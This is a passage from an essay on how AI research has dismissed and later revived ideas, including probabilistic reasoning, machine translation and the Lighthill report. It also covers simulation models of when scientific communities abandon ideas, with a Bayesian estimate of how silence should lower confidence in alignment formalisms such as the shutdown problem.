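The supporters of probability held their first conference on uncertainty in AI in Los Angeles in July 1985. According to Parsons in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, they felt the rest of the field was not giving them a fair hearing. Most researchers then thought that probabilistic methods needed too much data and computation for realistic applications. Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, argued against the supporters at the conference. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (1985), he held that ordinary probability could not handle vague statements, such as that Mary is "not very young".

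Heckerman recalls that critics were still in the majority after his result, and that their main remaining argument was that nobody had built a successful expert system on probability. He and Eric Horvitz, a fellow student, were already working with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani on one called Pathfinder, which diagnosed lymph node diseases from what a doctor saw under the microscope. Its first version used the independence assumption of idiot Bayes. They knew the assumption was inaccurate, but the system worked well enough for them to start a company. This account comes from Heckerman, who had a stake in the product, but it suggests that critics had overestimated the harm done by a false assumption.

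A larger version covered more than 60 diseases and 100 features. Even if the features were treated as independent, Nathwani would have had to supply almost ten thousand probabilities. Heckerman reduced the work by letting him compare diseases in pairs and give one set of numbers for all the diseases that a feature did not help distinguish.

Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* followed in 1988. Heckerman estimates that probability took about half a dozen years from the early 1980s to gain acceptance, though Charniak (1991) still thought the ideas had not spread much beyond the researchers who developed them. Shortliffe, who invented certainty factors, eventually changed sides too, concluding with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that Bayesian networks overcome many of the older model's limitations. The rejection of probability lasted about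 twenty years from the 1969 objection, but only a few years once somebody had a construction to show. Hayes himself had recommended Pearl's 1986 paper to the journal that published it.

### Sewall Wright's diagrams

The diagrams long predate the dispute. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) traces them to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who published a method called path analysis in 1921. Wright drew arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a number for the strength of the influence. Multiplying the numbers along each route between two variables, then adding the products, gives their correlation. If the only connection between *x* and *z* runs through *y*, and the two arrows have strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, the correlation between *x* and *z* is 0.2. As in a Bayesian network, a missing arrow is a claim that one variable does not directly influence another, and judgements about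 individual arrows determine the whole pattern of dependence.

Sixty-five years separate Wright's paper from Pearl's, nearly twice as long as Mendel's paper went unrecognized. But AI researchers did not get the idea by rediscovering Wright. The statistician I. J. Good and others developed similar diagrams independently in the 1960s. By Heckerman's account, Pearl began work on his networks after hearing Ron Howard speak about influence diagrams, which extend the same idea to decisions. Howard and his colleague James Matheson had been inspired by the diagrams in PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration whose designers had adapted them from certainty factors. Certainty factors, which AI researchers had used in place of probability, thus helped bring probability back into AI.

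### How far the critics were wrong

The 1969 objection was correct about the version of probabilistic reasoning it attacked. Nobody can fill in a table of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers for a large problem, and nobody has tried to revive that approach. Pearl's networks also left the other half of the objection unanswered, because a network relates a fixed list of variables, such as one house's alarm and two neighbours, and cannot express a statement about every alarm in the country.

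The mistake was to treat a full joint probability table and assuming all variables independent as the only choices. A careful reader in 1969 could have found this mistake, because the chain rule was standard and Wright's diagrams were in print. The second dismissal of neural networks was different, because no argument available at the time could have settled it. When an alignment formalism seems to make a problem intractable, this case is a reason to ask which assumption is responsible and whether anyone has tried to weaken it.

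Probability also had the advantage of being three centuries old and in daily use by physicists and statisticians. AI researchers could neglect it for twenty years and it would still keep its experts, its textbooks and its successes in other fields. But if the few people who work on an alignment formalism gave it up, no neighbouring field would keep it in use.

The recovery was not permanent. Deep neural networks have since displaced graphical models in many uses, including speech recognition, where a simple kind of graphical model had long been standard. After finishing his memoir, Heckerman noticed that modern machine-learning courses leave out many of the concepts it covers.

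## Other early verdicts on AI ideas, including those that proved right

Neural networks and probabilistic reasoning are famous because they recovered after being dismissed, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI researchers dismiss good ideas. A fair test would collect early verdicts regardless of what happened later, then check which proved right.

### Starting from the verdict

Selection on the outcome is easiest to see in a table that sorts ideas by their early reception and their later fate:

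| | Later held up | Did not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed early** | Multilayer neural networks | The single-layer perceptron as a general model of vision |
| **Praised early** | Computer-made glossaries for translators | Certainty factors |

Stories of delayed recognition cover only the dismissed ideas that later succeeded. The share of dismissals that were mistaken also depends on how many dismissed ideas failed. Suppose historians know of five dismissed ideas that later succeeded. If only five others failed, half the dismissals were wrong, but if 495 failed, one in a hundred was. Judging the experts also requires knowing how often the ideas they praised failed. If those fail as often as the ideas they dismiss, their verdicts don't help predict which ideas will succeed.

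The right-hand column is hard to fill because people seldom check old verdicts. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, complained in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) that British administrations often ask an expert to settle a controversy but have neither the time nor the inclination to look back at the answer. Two such expert reviews of AI research contain enough definite claims, with dates and reasons, for us to score the claims one by one.

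### Machine translation in 1966

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding research on machine translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned.

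The best-known conclusion of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) was that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee used "machine translation" to mean a program producing useful text with no human translation or editing. After eight years of work, a Georgetown University project still needed people to correct its output, and the correction took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a separate test, people reading raw machine output in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The report also printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article, two of which left many words in Russian.

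Hutchins objects that the committee compared these samples with tidy sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which could handle only a small, restricted set. The committee also didn't mention that two of the four systems were prototypes. But he agrees that the samples were poor.

Ten years later the claim was still right about general scientific text, but too pessimistic about what people would find useful. The US Air Force installed a system called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976 (Hutchins, 2014, *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*). One of the four samples that ALPAC printed probably came from Systran's precursor. Many readers accepted crude output because they wanted to know quickly what a document was about. Canada's Météo system, also from 1976, succeeded by translating only weather reports. The Commission's plans revived a subject that, according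 to *Machine Translation and Machine-Aided Translation*, many people had dismissed as one of the "great failures" of scientific research.

Fifty years later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported that the new system made about 60 per cent fewer errors than Google's previous one on several language pairs, and that its quality approached that of average bilingual people on some test sets. The committee had not ruled this out. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon. It also endorsed further research for its scientific value, as long as nobody justified it by the hope of better practical translation.

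A second claim was that nobody needed machine translation. ALPAC found that one government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. That service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine output that experts judged worse. The claim was sound for American agencies reading Russian science, the only customers the committee considered. Within ten years, multilingual governments and international trade had created more demand for translation in Europe, Canada and Japan than human translators could meet, so the claim did not hold in general. By 2016 free online translation was a mass-market product.

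The committee's third claim was that the money should go instead to machine aids, such as a glossary that a computer prints for each document. In a small German trial, translators without one took on average 66 per cent longer. The committee also described a system in Luxembourg that would print stored sentences resembling the one a translator was stuck on. The committee's advice lasted, and in the early 1990s companies began selling translation memories, which retrieve earlier translations in a similar way.

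The committee also wanted support for computational linguistics. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year and warned that experiments with miniature models of language had been seriously deceptive. He was right that scale mattered, although the programs that eventually translated well did not rely on grammars written by linguists.

### The method that later worked

ALPAC judged systems built from dictionaries and hand-written rules. The statistical method that eventually overtook them was older than any of those systems. Warren Weaver, a founder of machine translation, proposed it in 1949, and Wilks (1993) quotes a 1956 article that returned to the idea with virtually no experiments. Researchers had dropped the method before the committee met, so the committee never had a chance to reject it.

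A group at IBM took it up again about forty years after Weaver. To translate a French sentence *T*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, looked for the English sentence *S* most likely to have produced it. By Bayes' theorem, this is the sentence that maximises

$$\Pr(S)\,\Pr(T\mid S)$$

The first factor, the language model, is the probability that someone would write *S* in English. The second, the translation model, is the probability that a translator would turn *S* into *T*. "The dog black" and "the black dog" match "le chien noir" about equally well word for word, but the language model gives a higher probability to "the black dog".

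Both models learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in English and French. In one experiment Brown and colleagues began by treating 9,000 French words as equally likely translations of any English word, then adjusted 81 million parameters to fit 40,000 pairs of sentences. The program learned that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la". It also learned that "hear" most often becomes "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!".

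They blamed the long delay on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, and thought the theoretical objections were irrelevant. Computers in 1990 were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950. If they were right, more funding in 1966 could not have produced statistical translation, and funding rule-based systems would not have led to it. Even after 1990 the change was slow. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, judged that IBM's system had done better than many sceptics expected but was not yet as good as Systran. By 2014 few researchers still relied on rules alone.

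Hutchins says that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and left researchers almost ashamed to be interested in the subject, while work continued in Europe and Japan. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) suggested that the report might give machine translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But as with neural networks, part of the retreat came before the verdict. Projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended by 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963.

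### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his report in 1973. He may not have been wholly independent. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), citing Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), notes that the council gave him strong guidance about the findings it expected. John McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers.

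The *Lighthill Report* (1973) sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading handwriting or proving theorems. Category C was computer modelling of the brain and nervous system. Category B, which Lighthill called building robots, was meant to connect the other two and included general problem solving, conversation and games. He found respectable progress in A and C but thought B was failing.

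His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. With 30 options at each step, there are 900 sequences of two steps and about 590 trillion of ten. In comments printed with the report, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that B really stood for basic research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He doubted that A and C could flourish without it.

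| Claim in 1972 | About 1983 | About 2023 | Had he judged the method that later worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation succeeds only if programmers build in detailed knowledge of one subject | Right | Wrong | No, programs now learn the knowledge from data |
| Handwriting recognition is out of reach | Right | Wrong | No, neural networks |
| Programs can learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary | Doubtful | Wrong | No, statistical models and then neural networks |
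| Chess masters easily beat the best programs | Borderline | Wrong | Partly, faster search with a hand-made evaluation |
| A general-purpose problem solver is as remote as ever | Right | Wrong | No, large neural networks trained on text |
| Models of the brain will advance if they stay close to experimental data | Right | Right | Yes |

In support of his first claim, Lighthill cited DENDRAL, a program that used extensive knowledge of chemistry to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN and the other expert systems of the next decade also supported the claim. Handwriting recognition took about twenty-five years, until neural networks were reading cheques in the late 1990s. His claim about speech held up worst. By 1983 IBM researchers were applying statistical methods to continuous speech, and Brown and colleagues later cited their success as a reason to try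 the same approach in translation.

In 1972, the best chess programs played at the level of an experienced English club player. They searched a few moves ahead and scored the positions with a formula that people had written, so Lighthill attributed the intelligence to those people and only the speed to the machine. A program called Belle earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which divided the work between machine and people in much the same way, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Lighthill also reported that experts did not consider learning programs applicable to chess. That view held until 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

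Lighthill's claim about general problem solvers covered only the twentieth century. Scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that exceeded human intelligence by 2000. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought general systems that learn from a large store of knowledge were unrealistic in that century, and he was closer to the truth than his correspondents. He refused to speculate beyond 2000, so the 2023 column tests something he never forecast, but it is still a fair test for anyone who took his report as a reason to close the subject for good.

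Some researchers had recovered their optimism after Terry Winograd wrote a program that could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it, but warned that the combinatorial explosion would prevent its methods from being extended to a much wider world. Programs can now converse about almost anything, but they learned to do so from vast amounts of text and are not based on Winograd's methods.

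Lighthill put neural networks in category C, and he saw some value in theorists' work on networks that could recall and classify, provided they respected the biological evidence. He had therefore approved, as brain science, of the approach that later overturned most of the verdicts in his table. His report nevertheless caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next major initiative began with a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey programme, which was partly a response to a new project in Japan.

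### Two ideas that kept their backers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Over ten years it spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, on a new kind of computer that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. The planners expected such machines to translate, understand speech and give expert advice. Researchers built parallel machines, with a logic programming language and an operating system to run on them. But ordinary computers were improving quickly, companies did not adopt the designs, and the ministry eventually gave the software away.

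Participants in Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, including its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, defended it as research that had produced working parallel systems and trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. This is a reasonable defence of the spending, but the prediction that logic machines would be the basis of the next generation of computing still failed.

Cyc had even more time. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas that American companies had formed partly out of worry about Japan. He agreed with Lighthill that programs need a great deal of human knowledge, and concluded that people should write down common sense, rule by rule, until the program had enough of it to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the work would take 350 person-years. In an obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu (2025) puts the total after forty years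 at some 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million rules, with no evidence of general intelligence.

In Cyc's favor, the company Lenat founded in the 1990s sold the technology to hospitals and government agencies. In 2023, shortly before his death, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models are unreliable reasoners and could learn from a system that shows every step of its argument. Combining the two may yet prove useful. By then, though, programs had acquired broad everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it down as rules. Cyc's original plan did not work despite forty years of support, which is more than most neglected ideas get.

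### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offers an explanation for why some ideas lose unfairly. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications that can run in parallel. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s were poor at running them that way, while graphics chips happened to be good at it. Hooker mentions a 2012 experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

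Statistical translation fits Hooker's account well, if Brown and colleagues were right about what had held it back. The Fifth Generation project is a counterexample to any simple version of that account, because its engineers designed the machines to suit the idea and the idea still failed. Hooker's cases also have the same weakness as Mendel's. We know that unsuitable hardware held neural networks back because they later succeeded, and nobody can list the ideas that had the wrong hardware and would have failed on the right hardware too.

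An alignment formalism needs no special chip, since anyone can check a proof about the shutdown button on paper. Bad luck with hardware therefore cannot excuse a false theorem or an unsolved problem. Pearl's Bayesian networks returned to favour because of better mathematics, and a stuck formalism would need the same.

Hardware could still have contributed indirectly to the verdict of "irrelevant". The shutdown model describes an agent with an explicit utility function, while graphics chips favoured neural networks, in which nobody writes such a function down. On different hardware, engineers might have built agents closer to the model. A defender who makes this argument should say what kind of future system would make the formalism relevant again, since otherwise the same excuse could be made for any unfashionable idea.

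### How often the verdicts were wrong

Seven of the nine claims in the two reports were dismissive. After ten years, four of those seven were still true, two had proved wrong (that nobody needed machine translation, and that speech programs could learn only a few words), and the one about chess was borderline. After fifty years, none of the seven was still true.

Seven claims are too few to support the simple rule they suggest, that critics are fairly reliable over a decade and useless over half a century. The claims are also not independent. Programs that learn from large amounts of data on fast computers upset nearly all of them, so they amount to perhaps one or two separate observations. The sample is also hand-picked. Historians remember ALPAC and Lighthill because the subjects they criticised recovered, while the Fifth Generation project and Cyc are here because they disappointed. Measuring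 an actual error rate would require something like taking every proposal that a funder turned down in one year and following each for decades.

These cases suggest that verdicts on particular methods last better than verdicts on goals. The claims that time overturned mostly concerned goals, such as translation, handwriting or general problem solving. Among methods, rule-based translation gave way to statistics, Winograd's methods did not spread beyond small worlds, and the single-layer perceptron stayed limited. Multilayer neural networks are the major exception. A verdict against the 2015 shutdown model concerns a method, so it deserves much more trust than a claim that nobody will ever build a capable agent that accepts correction, which concerns a goal.

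## Mathematical models of when to give up on an idea

Old verdicts on AI are too few to show how often experts abandon good ideas, and nobody knows how many of the ideas abandoned in other fields were good. In a mathematical model, the builder decides which idea is better and can then count how often a simulated community drops it. Such models show when a group of careful researchers is likely to give up too soon. A simpler calculation shows how much each year without success should lower a single observer's estimate of the chance that an idea is sound.

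### Early bad luck

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers with two treatments for a disease. They know the success rate of the old treatment, but the new one may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so two use the new one and two use the old one.

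Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly badly. Each produces a result that has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, everyone who hears of such a result should multiply their odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. After two such results, the most optimistic researcher's probability has fallen from 0.66 to 0.46, and the other three are lower still. All four now prefer the old treatment, and because using it yields no information about the new one, they will never find the mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

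None of the researchers in this example reasoned badly. If the most optimistic one had seen only her own result, she would have ended at about 0.56 and run another trial, but her colleague's data made her stop. This is a bandit problem. Thompson's 1933 rule handles such problems by continuing to give some patients the treatment that looks worse, whereas the researchers in Zollman's model never try the option that looks worse. He thinks that scientists mostly behave this way too, because their careers reward current success.

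The full model, which he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, runs in rounds:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better.
2. Each applies the method that looks better to them a fixed number of times and counts the successes.
3. Each sees their own count and those of their neighbours in a network, and updates by Bayes' rule.
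4. The rounds continue until everyone uses the old method, or until everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure of the new one.

In the standard version, the old method works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher makes 1,000 attempts a round. When ten researchers all see one another's results, the community settles on the better method in about 89 per cent of simulations. When the ten are arranged in a ring and each sees only the results of two neighbours, the figure rises to about 97 per cent. Adding to the ring one researcher whose results everyone sees makes the community less reliable than the plain ring does, but more reliable than full sharing does.

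Full sharing is much faster, however. Zollman also tested every network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. The best predictor of success was low density, meaning that few of the possible links existed. In a sparse network, a run of bad results reaches only some of the researchers, and others keep testing. When only one researcher in a group of six was still using the new method, the chance that nobody would use it in the next round was almost three times as high in a fully linked group as in the most reliable network.

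The only permanent error in the model is abandoning the new method when it is better. If the old method is better, every connected group eventually finds this out, though a sparse network takes longer. Patience can therefore delay the right conclusion but never prevent it, so the model favors arguments for waiting.

### Palmer's stomach samples

In later work Zollman illustrated the danger with the history of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper small intestine. From the 1870s physicians had some evidence for two explanations, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined samples from the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation and worked on controlling acid.

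By 1978 doctors were reporting that acid-reducing treatment only controlled ulcers, and that symptoms returned when it stopped. The next year Robin Warren saw bacteria in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall published their findings in 1984, but colleagues who trusted Palmer's study received them coolly. Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers eventually replicated the work, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

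As in the model, researchers in the thirty years between Palmer's study and the 1984 paper could not learn from refining antacids whether antibiotics cured ulcers, so the abandoned explanation had little chance to recover.

But Palmer's mistake came from his method rather than bad luck. He used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, when a silver stain, which pathologists then used mainly for nerve tissue, shows them well. Examining another thousand patients would have led him to the same wrong conclusion. The field also had a dissenter. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, by all reports very successfully, but failed to publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him. Less communication would not have helped Lykoudis, who needed readers, or the field, which needed someone to question the stain. This is also another story that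 people tell because the dismissed idea won.

### Hearing verdicts without the evidence

The simulated researchers see one another's data, but people who judge a formalism from outside often hear only other people's conclusions, which can mislead them more. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private, and each then announces which colour seems more common in the bag.

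Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, so that draw and yours together contain at least as many reds as blues. The second announcement makes red slightly more likely. The third adds almost nothing, because that person would have said red after nearly any draw. So you say red, and so does everyone after you. Economists call this an information cascade. In the same way, a dozen people may call a formalism dead when only two of them have studied it.

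In laboratory versions of the game, groups mostly waste information, as the theory predicts. But some players follow their own draw against the majority, which gives later players new evidence. A cascade can also end if some player may hold evidence strong enough to outweigh all the earlier announcements. A proof or a working construction can be that strong, so a mathematical subject has some protection from cascades, provided that people check the proof. Critics can protect it further by publishing their reasons along with their verdict.

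### When the danger is small

The case for less communication weakened when other philosophers varied the model's numbers. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports at least 10,000 simulations for each of many settings. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage over full sharing fell below two percentage points once the better method worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

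When a method works 50.1 per cent of the time, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 attempts will contain fewer than 500 successes and so count as evidence against it. That share falls to about 25 per cent when the method works 51 per cent of the time, and to about 5 per cent when it works 52.5 per cent of the time. Once misleading batches are rare, hiding them from colleagues has little benefit.

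Larger groups are also more reliable. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between the methods, full sharing found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully linked group. Smaller batches of data had the opposite effect and widened the ring's advantage. The ring was at least as reliable as full sharing in every setting.

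Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when inquiry is hard because there are few researchers, few data and little difference between the theories. Even then, they prefer other remedies. Researchers who are stubborn, or who deliberately explore the less promising theory, can keep it under study without anyone withholding results. In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published abstract omits the phrase.

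Alignment formalisms seem to belong at the hard end of this range. Few people work on them, and according to Alex_Altair, agent foundations has hardly any experimental data. The risk of giving up on them too soon is therefore real, but the percentages do not apply to them. A theorist who fails to solve the shutdown problem has no equivalent to a count of successes in 1,000 attempts, and no agreed way to convert the failure into odds.

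A more modest claim survives the criticism, that a community should keep some variety of opinion for a while. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this held in all the models they discussed. But the variety has to be temporary. When Zollman later simulated researchers with strong initial opinions, which take a great deal of evidence to shift, full sharing became the best arrangement because stubbornness alone kept some of them working on the alternatives. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly informed did badly, and many had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

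Later work has mostly supported this view. In his 2025 review, Zollman reports that variety helps with hard problems and hardly matters for easy ones. He adds that groups tend to have too little of it, because whoever tests the less promising option accepts worse odds, while everyone can use what they learn. In several experiments with human volunteers, limiting information sometimes improved a group's search.

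Another set of simulations suggests that always copying the best available solution can hurt a group. In *Better than Best*, groups could do better when each member instead copied a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own.

The effect of sharing information depends on who talks to whom. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, simulated 100 honest agents who reasoned perfectly. Each began with one observation of known quality, and most of the observations were right. When the agents talked to others of all opinions, unlimited sharing brought nearly everyone to the truth. When they sought out agents who already agreed with them, unlimited sharing split them into two confident camps, and limiting how much they could share in each conversation gave better results. A similar split could occur over a formalism whose defenders write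 for one forum and whose critics write for another, although the simulation does not model giving up, since no new evidence arrives.

### Dividing the effort

If some variety is worth keeping, somebody has to work on the approach that looks worse. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested that a community of scientists who each sensibly choose the most promising method could do a poor job as a group, and that people with less noble motives might do better.

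Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 researchers can work on either a leading approach or a trailing one. With *n* people, the leading approach succeeds with probability 0.8 × *n*/(*n* + 10) and the trailing one with probability 0.4 × *n*/(*n* + 10), so each additional person adds less than the one before. If everyone joins the leader, the chance of success is 73 per cent. If 70 work on the leader and 30 on the other, the leader has a 70 per cent chance and the other a 30 per cent chance. Assuming that the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.7, or 79 per cent. No other split does noticeably better.

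Researchers who wanted only to back the likelier approach would all join the leading one. Suppose instead that each successful approach earns a prize, and that everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of winning. With all 100 researchers on the leading approach, each has a 0.73 per cent chance of a prize, while the first to switch would have a 3.6 per cent chance. People would keep switching until the chances were equal, which happens with exactly 70 on the leading approach and 30 on the other, when everybody has a 1 per cent chance. In this example, competition for prizes produces nearly the best division of labour.

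Zollman dislikes this solution because it asks scientists to pursue theories they believe are wrong. The researchers in his model always pursue the theory they think is best, and they choose differently because they started with different beliefs and have seen different results. The distinction hardly matters to a funder, who can openly pay for work on the trailing approach as a hedge.

Kitcher's argument for dividing researchers between approaches is weaker in a small field. With ten researchers and the same formulas, putting everyone on the leading approach gives a 40.0 per cent chance of success. Moving one person to the other approach raises it only to 40.2, and moving two lowers it to 39.9. Dividing researchers helps when the leading approach has so many people that another one adds almost nothing. It helps less if both approaches depend on the same doubtful assumption, since they would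 then tend to fail together. Kitcher's reasoning therefore supports adding a small team on a neglected formalism beside a crowded mainstream more than it supports splitting a handful of theorists among several formalisms.

### A rule without a time limit

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further than Kitcher and wanted scientists to defend rivals to an accepted theory, because the theory's failures often show up only by comparison with its rivals. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated this idea with two old theories of burning. One holds that a burning solid gives off a substance called phlogiston and so gets lighter, and the other that it takes up oxygen and gets heavier. Eight agents measured the gas that the fire absorbed, for which both theories predict the same result, and eight measured the change in mass,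 for which their predictions differ.

Every agent held both theories and weighted each by how well it was doing. When the two groups exchanged only their estimates of what each theory implied, those measuring gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also exchanged the weights, both groups came to favour oxygen.

Feyerabend also objected to patience as a policy. Imre Lakatos argued that scientists should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories built around a common core, rather than a single theory. A programme is progressive while it predicts new facts and some of the predictions succeed, and degenerating when its supporters only patch it to fit facts that others have found. Lakatos allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme because such programmes sometimes recover. Feyerabend replied that if they may wait, they may always wait a little longer, so a rule without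 a time limit forbids nothing. But a fixed limit would be arbitrary, and a limit of ten years would have ended work on multilayer neural networks well before 1986.

Lakatos answered that people may persist with a degenerating programme as long as they publicly admit how badly it is doing, so his rule does forbid hiding a poor record. Meanwhile, journals may reject their papers and funders may refuse them money.

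The best reply builds on that answer and replaces the time limit with a falling level of support. A programme loses part of its funding for each year without progress, but funding doesn't have to end in any particular year. A supporter who asks for one more year is then asking for a smaller sum than last time, and Kitcher's argument shows why the sum need not reach zero while the mainstream is crowded. This does not show which rate of decline is right. To choose one, a funder needs to estimate how much a year without progress should lower the odds that an idea will succeed.

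### How much silence should lower the odds

Let *p* be the probability, before any waiting, that an idea is sound. Let *S* be the chance that a sound idea is still unrecognised after *t* years, and assume for now that nobody ever recognises an unsound one. Silence can then come about in two ways. The idea is sound and still waiting, with probability *pS*, or it is unsound, with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that a silent idea is sound is the first of these as a share of the total:

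$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{silent for } t \text{ years})=\frac{pS}{pS+1-p}$$

Silence multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by *S*, whatever the initial odds.

The usual first guess for *S* assumes that a sound idea has the same chance of recognition in every year, which makes the waiting times exponential. If the mean wait is *m* years, then *S* = e^(−*t*/*m*). With a prior of 10 per cent and ten years without recognition, a mean wait of 15 years gives an *S* of 0.51, and the chance that the idea is sound falls to 0.051/0.951, or 5.4 per cent. A mean wait of 5 years gives an *S* of 0.14, and the chance falls to 1.5 per cent. The table gives other combinations with the same prior.

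| Silent years | Mean wait 5 years | Mean wait 15 years | Mean wait 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2.8% | 5.4% |

All the inputs are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on the mean wait before a sound idea succeeds. Two people who agree on the prior and on the ten years of silence can still reach estimates that differ by a factor of nearly four if one expects a much shorter wait than the other. Marvin Denicoff, who thought that programmes made most of their progress in the first few years, was in effect assuming a short wait, while defenders who cite Mendel assume a long one. Measured rates show that five more quiet years cut a physics paper's chance of recognition to about a third. That would fit a mean wait of four or five years, but the rates describe citations over a limited period, not soundness.

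We can't estimate the mean wait from the famous cases either. Suppose that half of all sound ideas wait 5 years on average and half wait 30. The first ten years of silence multiply the odds that an idea is sound by 0.43, but the next ten multiply them by 0.62, because most sound ideas still waiting by then are slow ones. If waits vary this way, early silence is stronger evidence against an idea than later silence, and a twenty-first year adds comparatively little.

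The result also depends on the assumption that unsound ideas never win recognition. Certainty factors were successful in AI for a decade before researchers understood how much the model took for granted. If unsound ideas sometimes catch on, the term 1 − *p* in the formula should be multiplied by the chance that an unsound idea is still unrecognised. If one in five unsound ideas catches on within ten years, the probability that the idea is sound rises from 5.4 to 6.7 per cent with the 15-year mean. In a field where sound and unsound ideas were equally likely to become fashionable, a lack of recognition would be no evidence about whether an idea is sound.

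Specialists have often already read the work on an alignment formalism, so it makes more sense to wait for a solution than for recognition. For the shutdown problem, a solution could be a construction that meets all five conditions. The same formula applies, with *p* as the chance that a solution exists and *S* as the chance that, if one exists, nobody would have found it yet. Whether to give up depends on the resulting figure, on what a solution would be worth and, if powerful AI may be near, on whether it would come in time.

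Counting years also assumes a steady effort. Suppose that finding a solution takes 150 person-years on average. With ten people working full time, the mean wait is 15 years, and ten years of failure lower the chance that a solution exists from 10 to 5.4 per cent. With thirty people, the mean wait is 5 years, and the same ten years lower the chance to 1.5 per cent. If nobody works on the problem, *S* stays at 1 and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The years after a field abandons a formalism are therefore no further evidence against it.

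## Alignment formalisms judged to have failed, and what happened next

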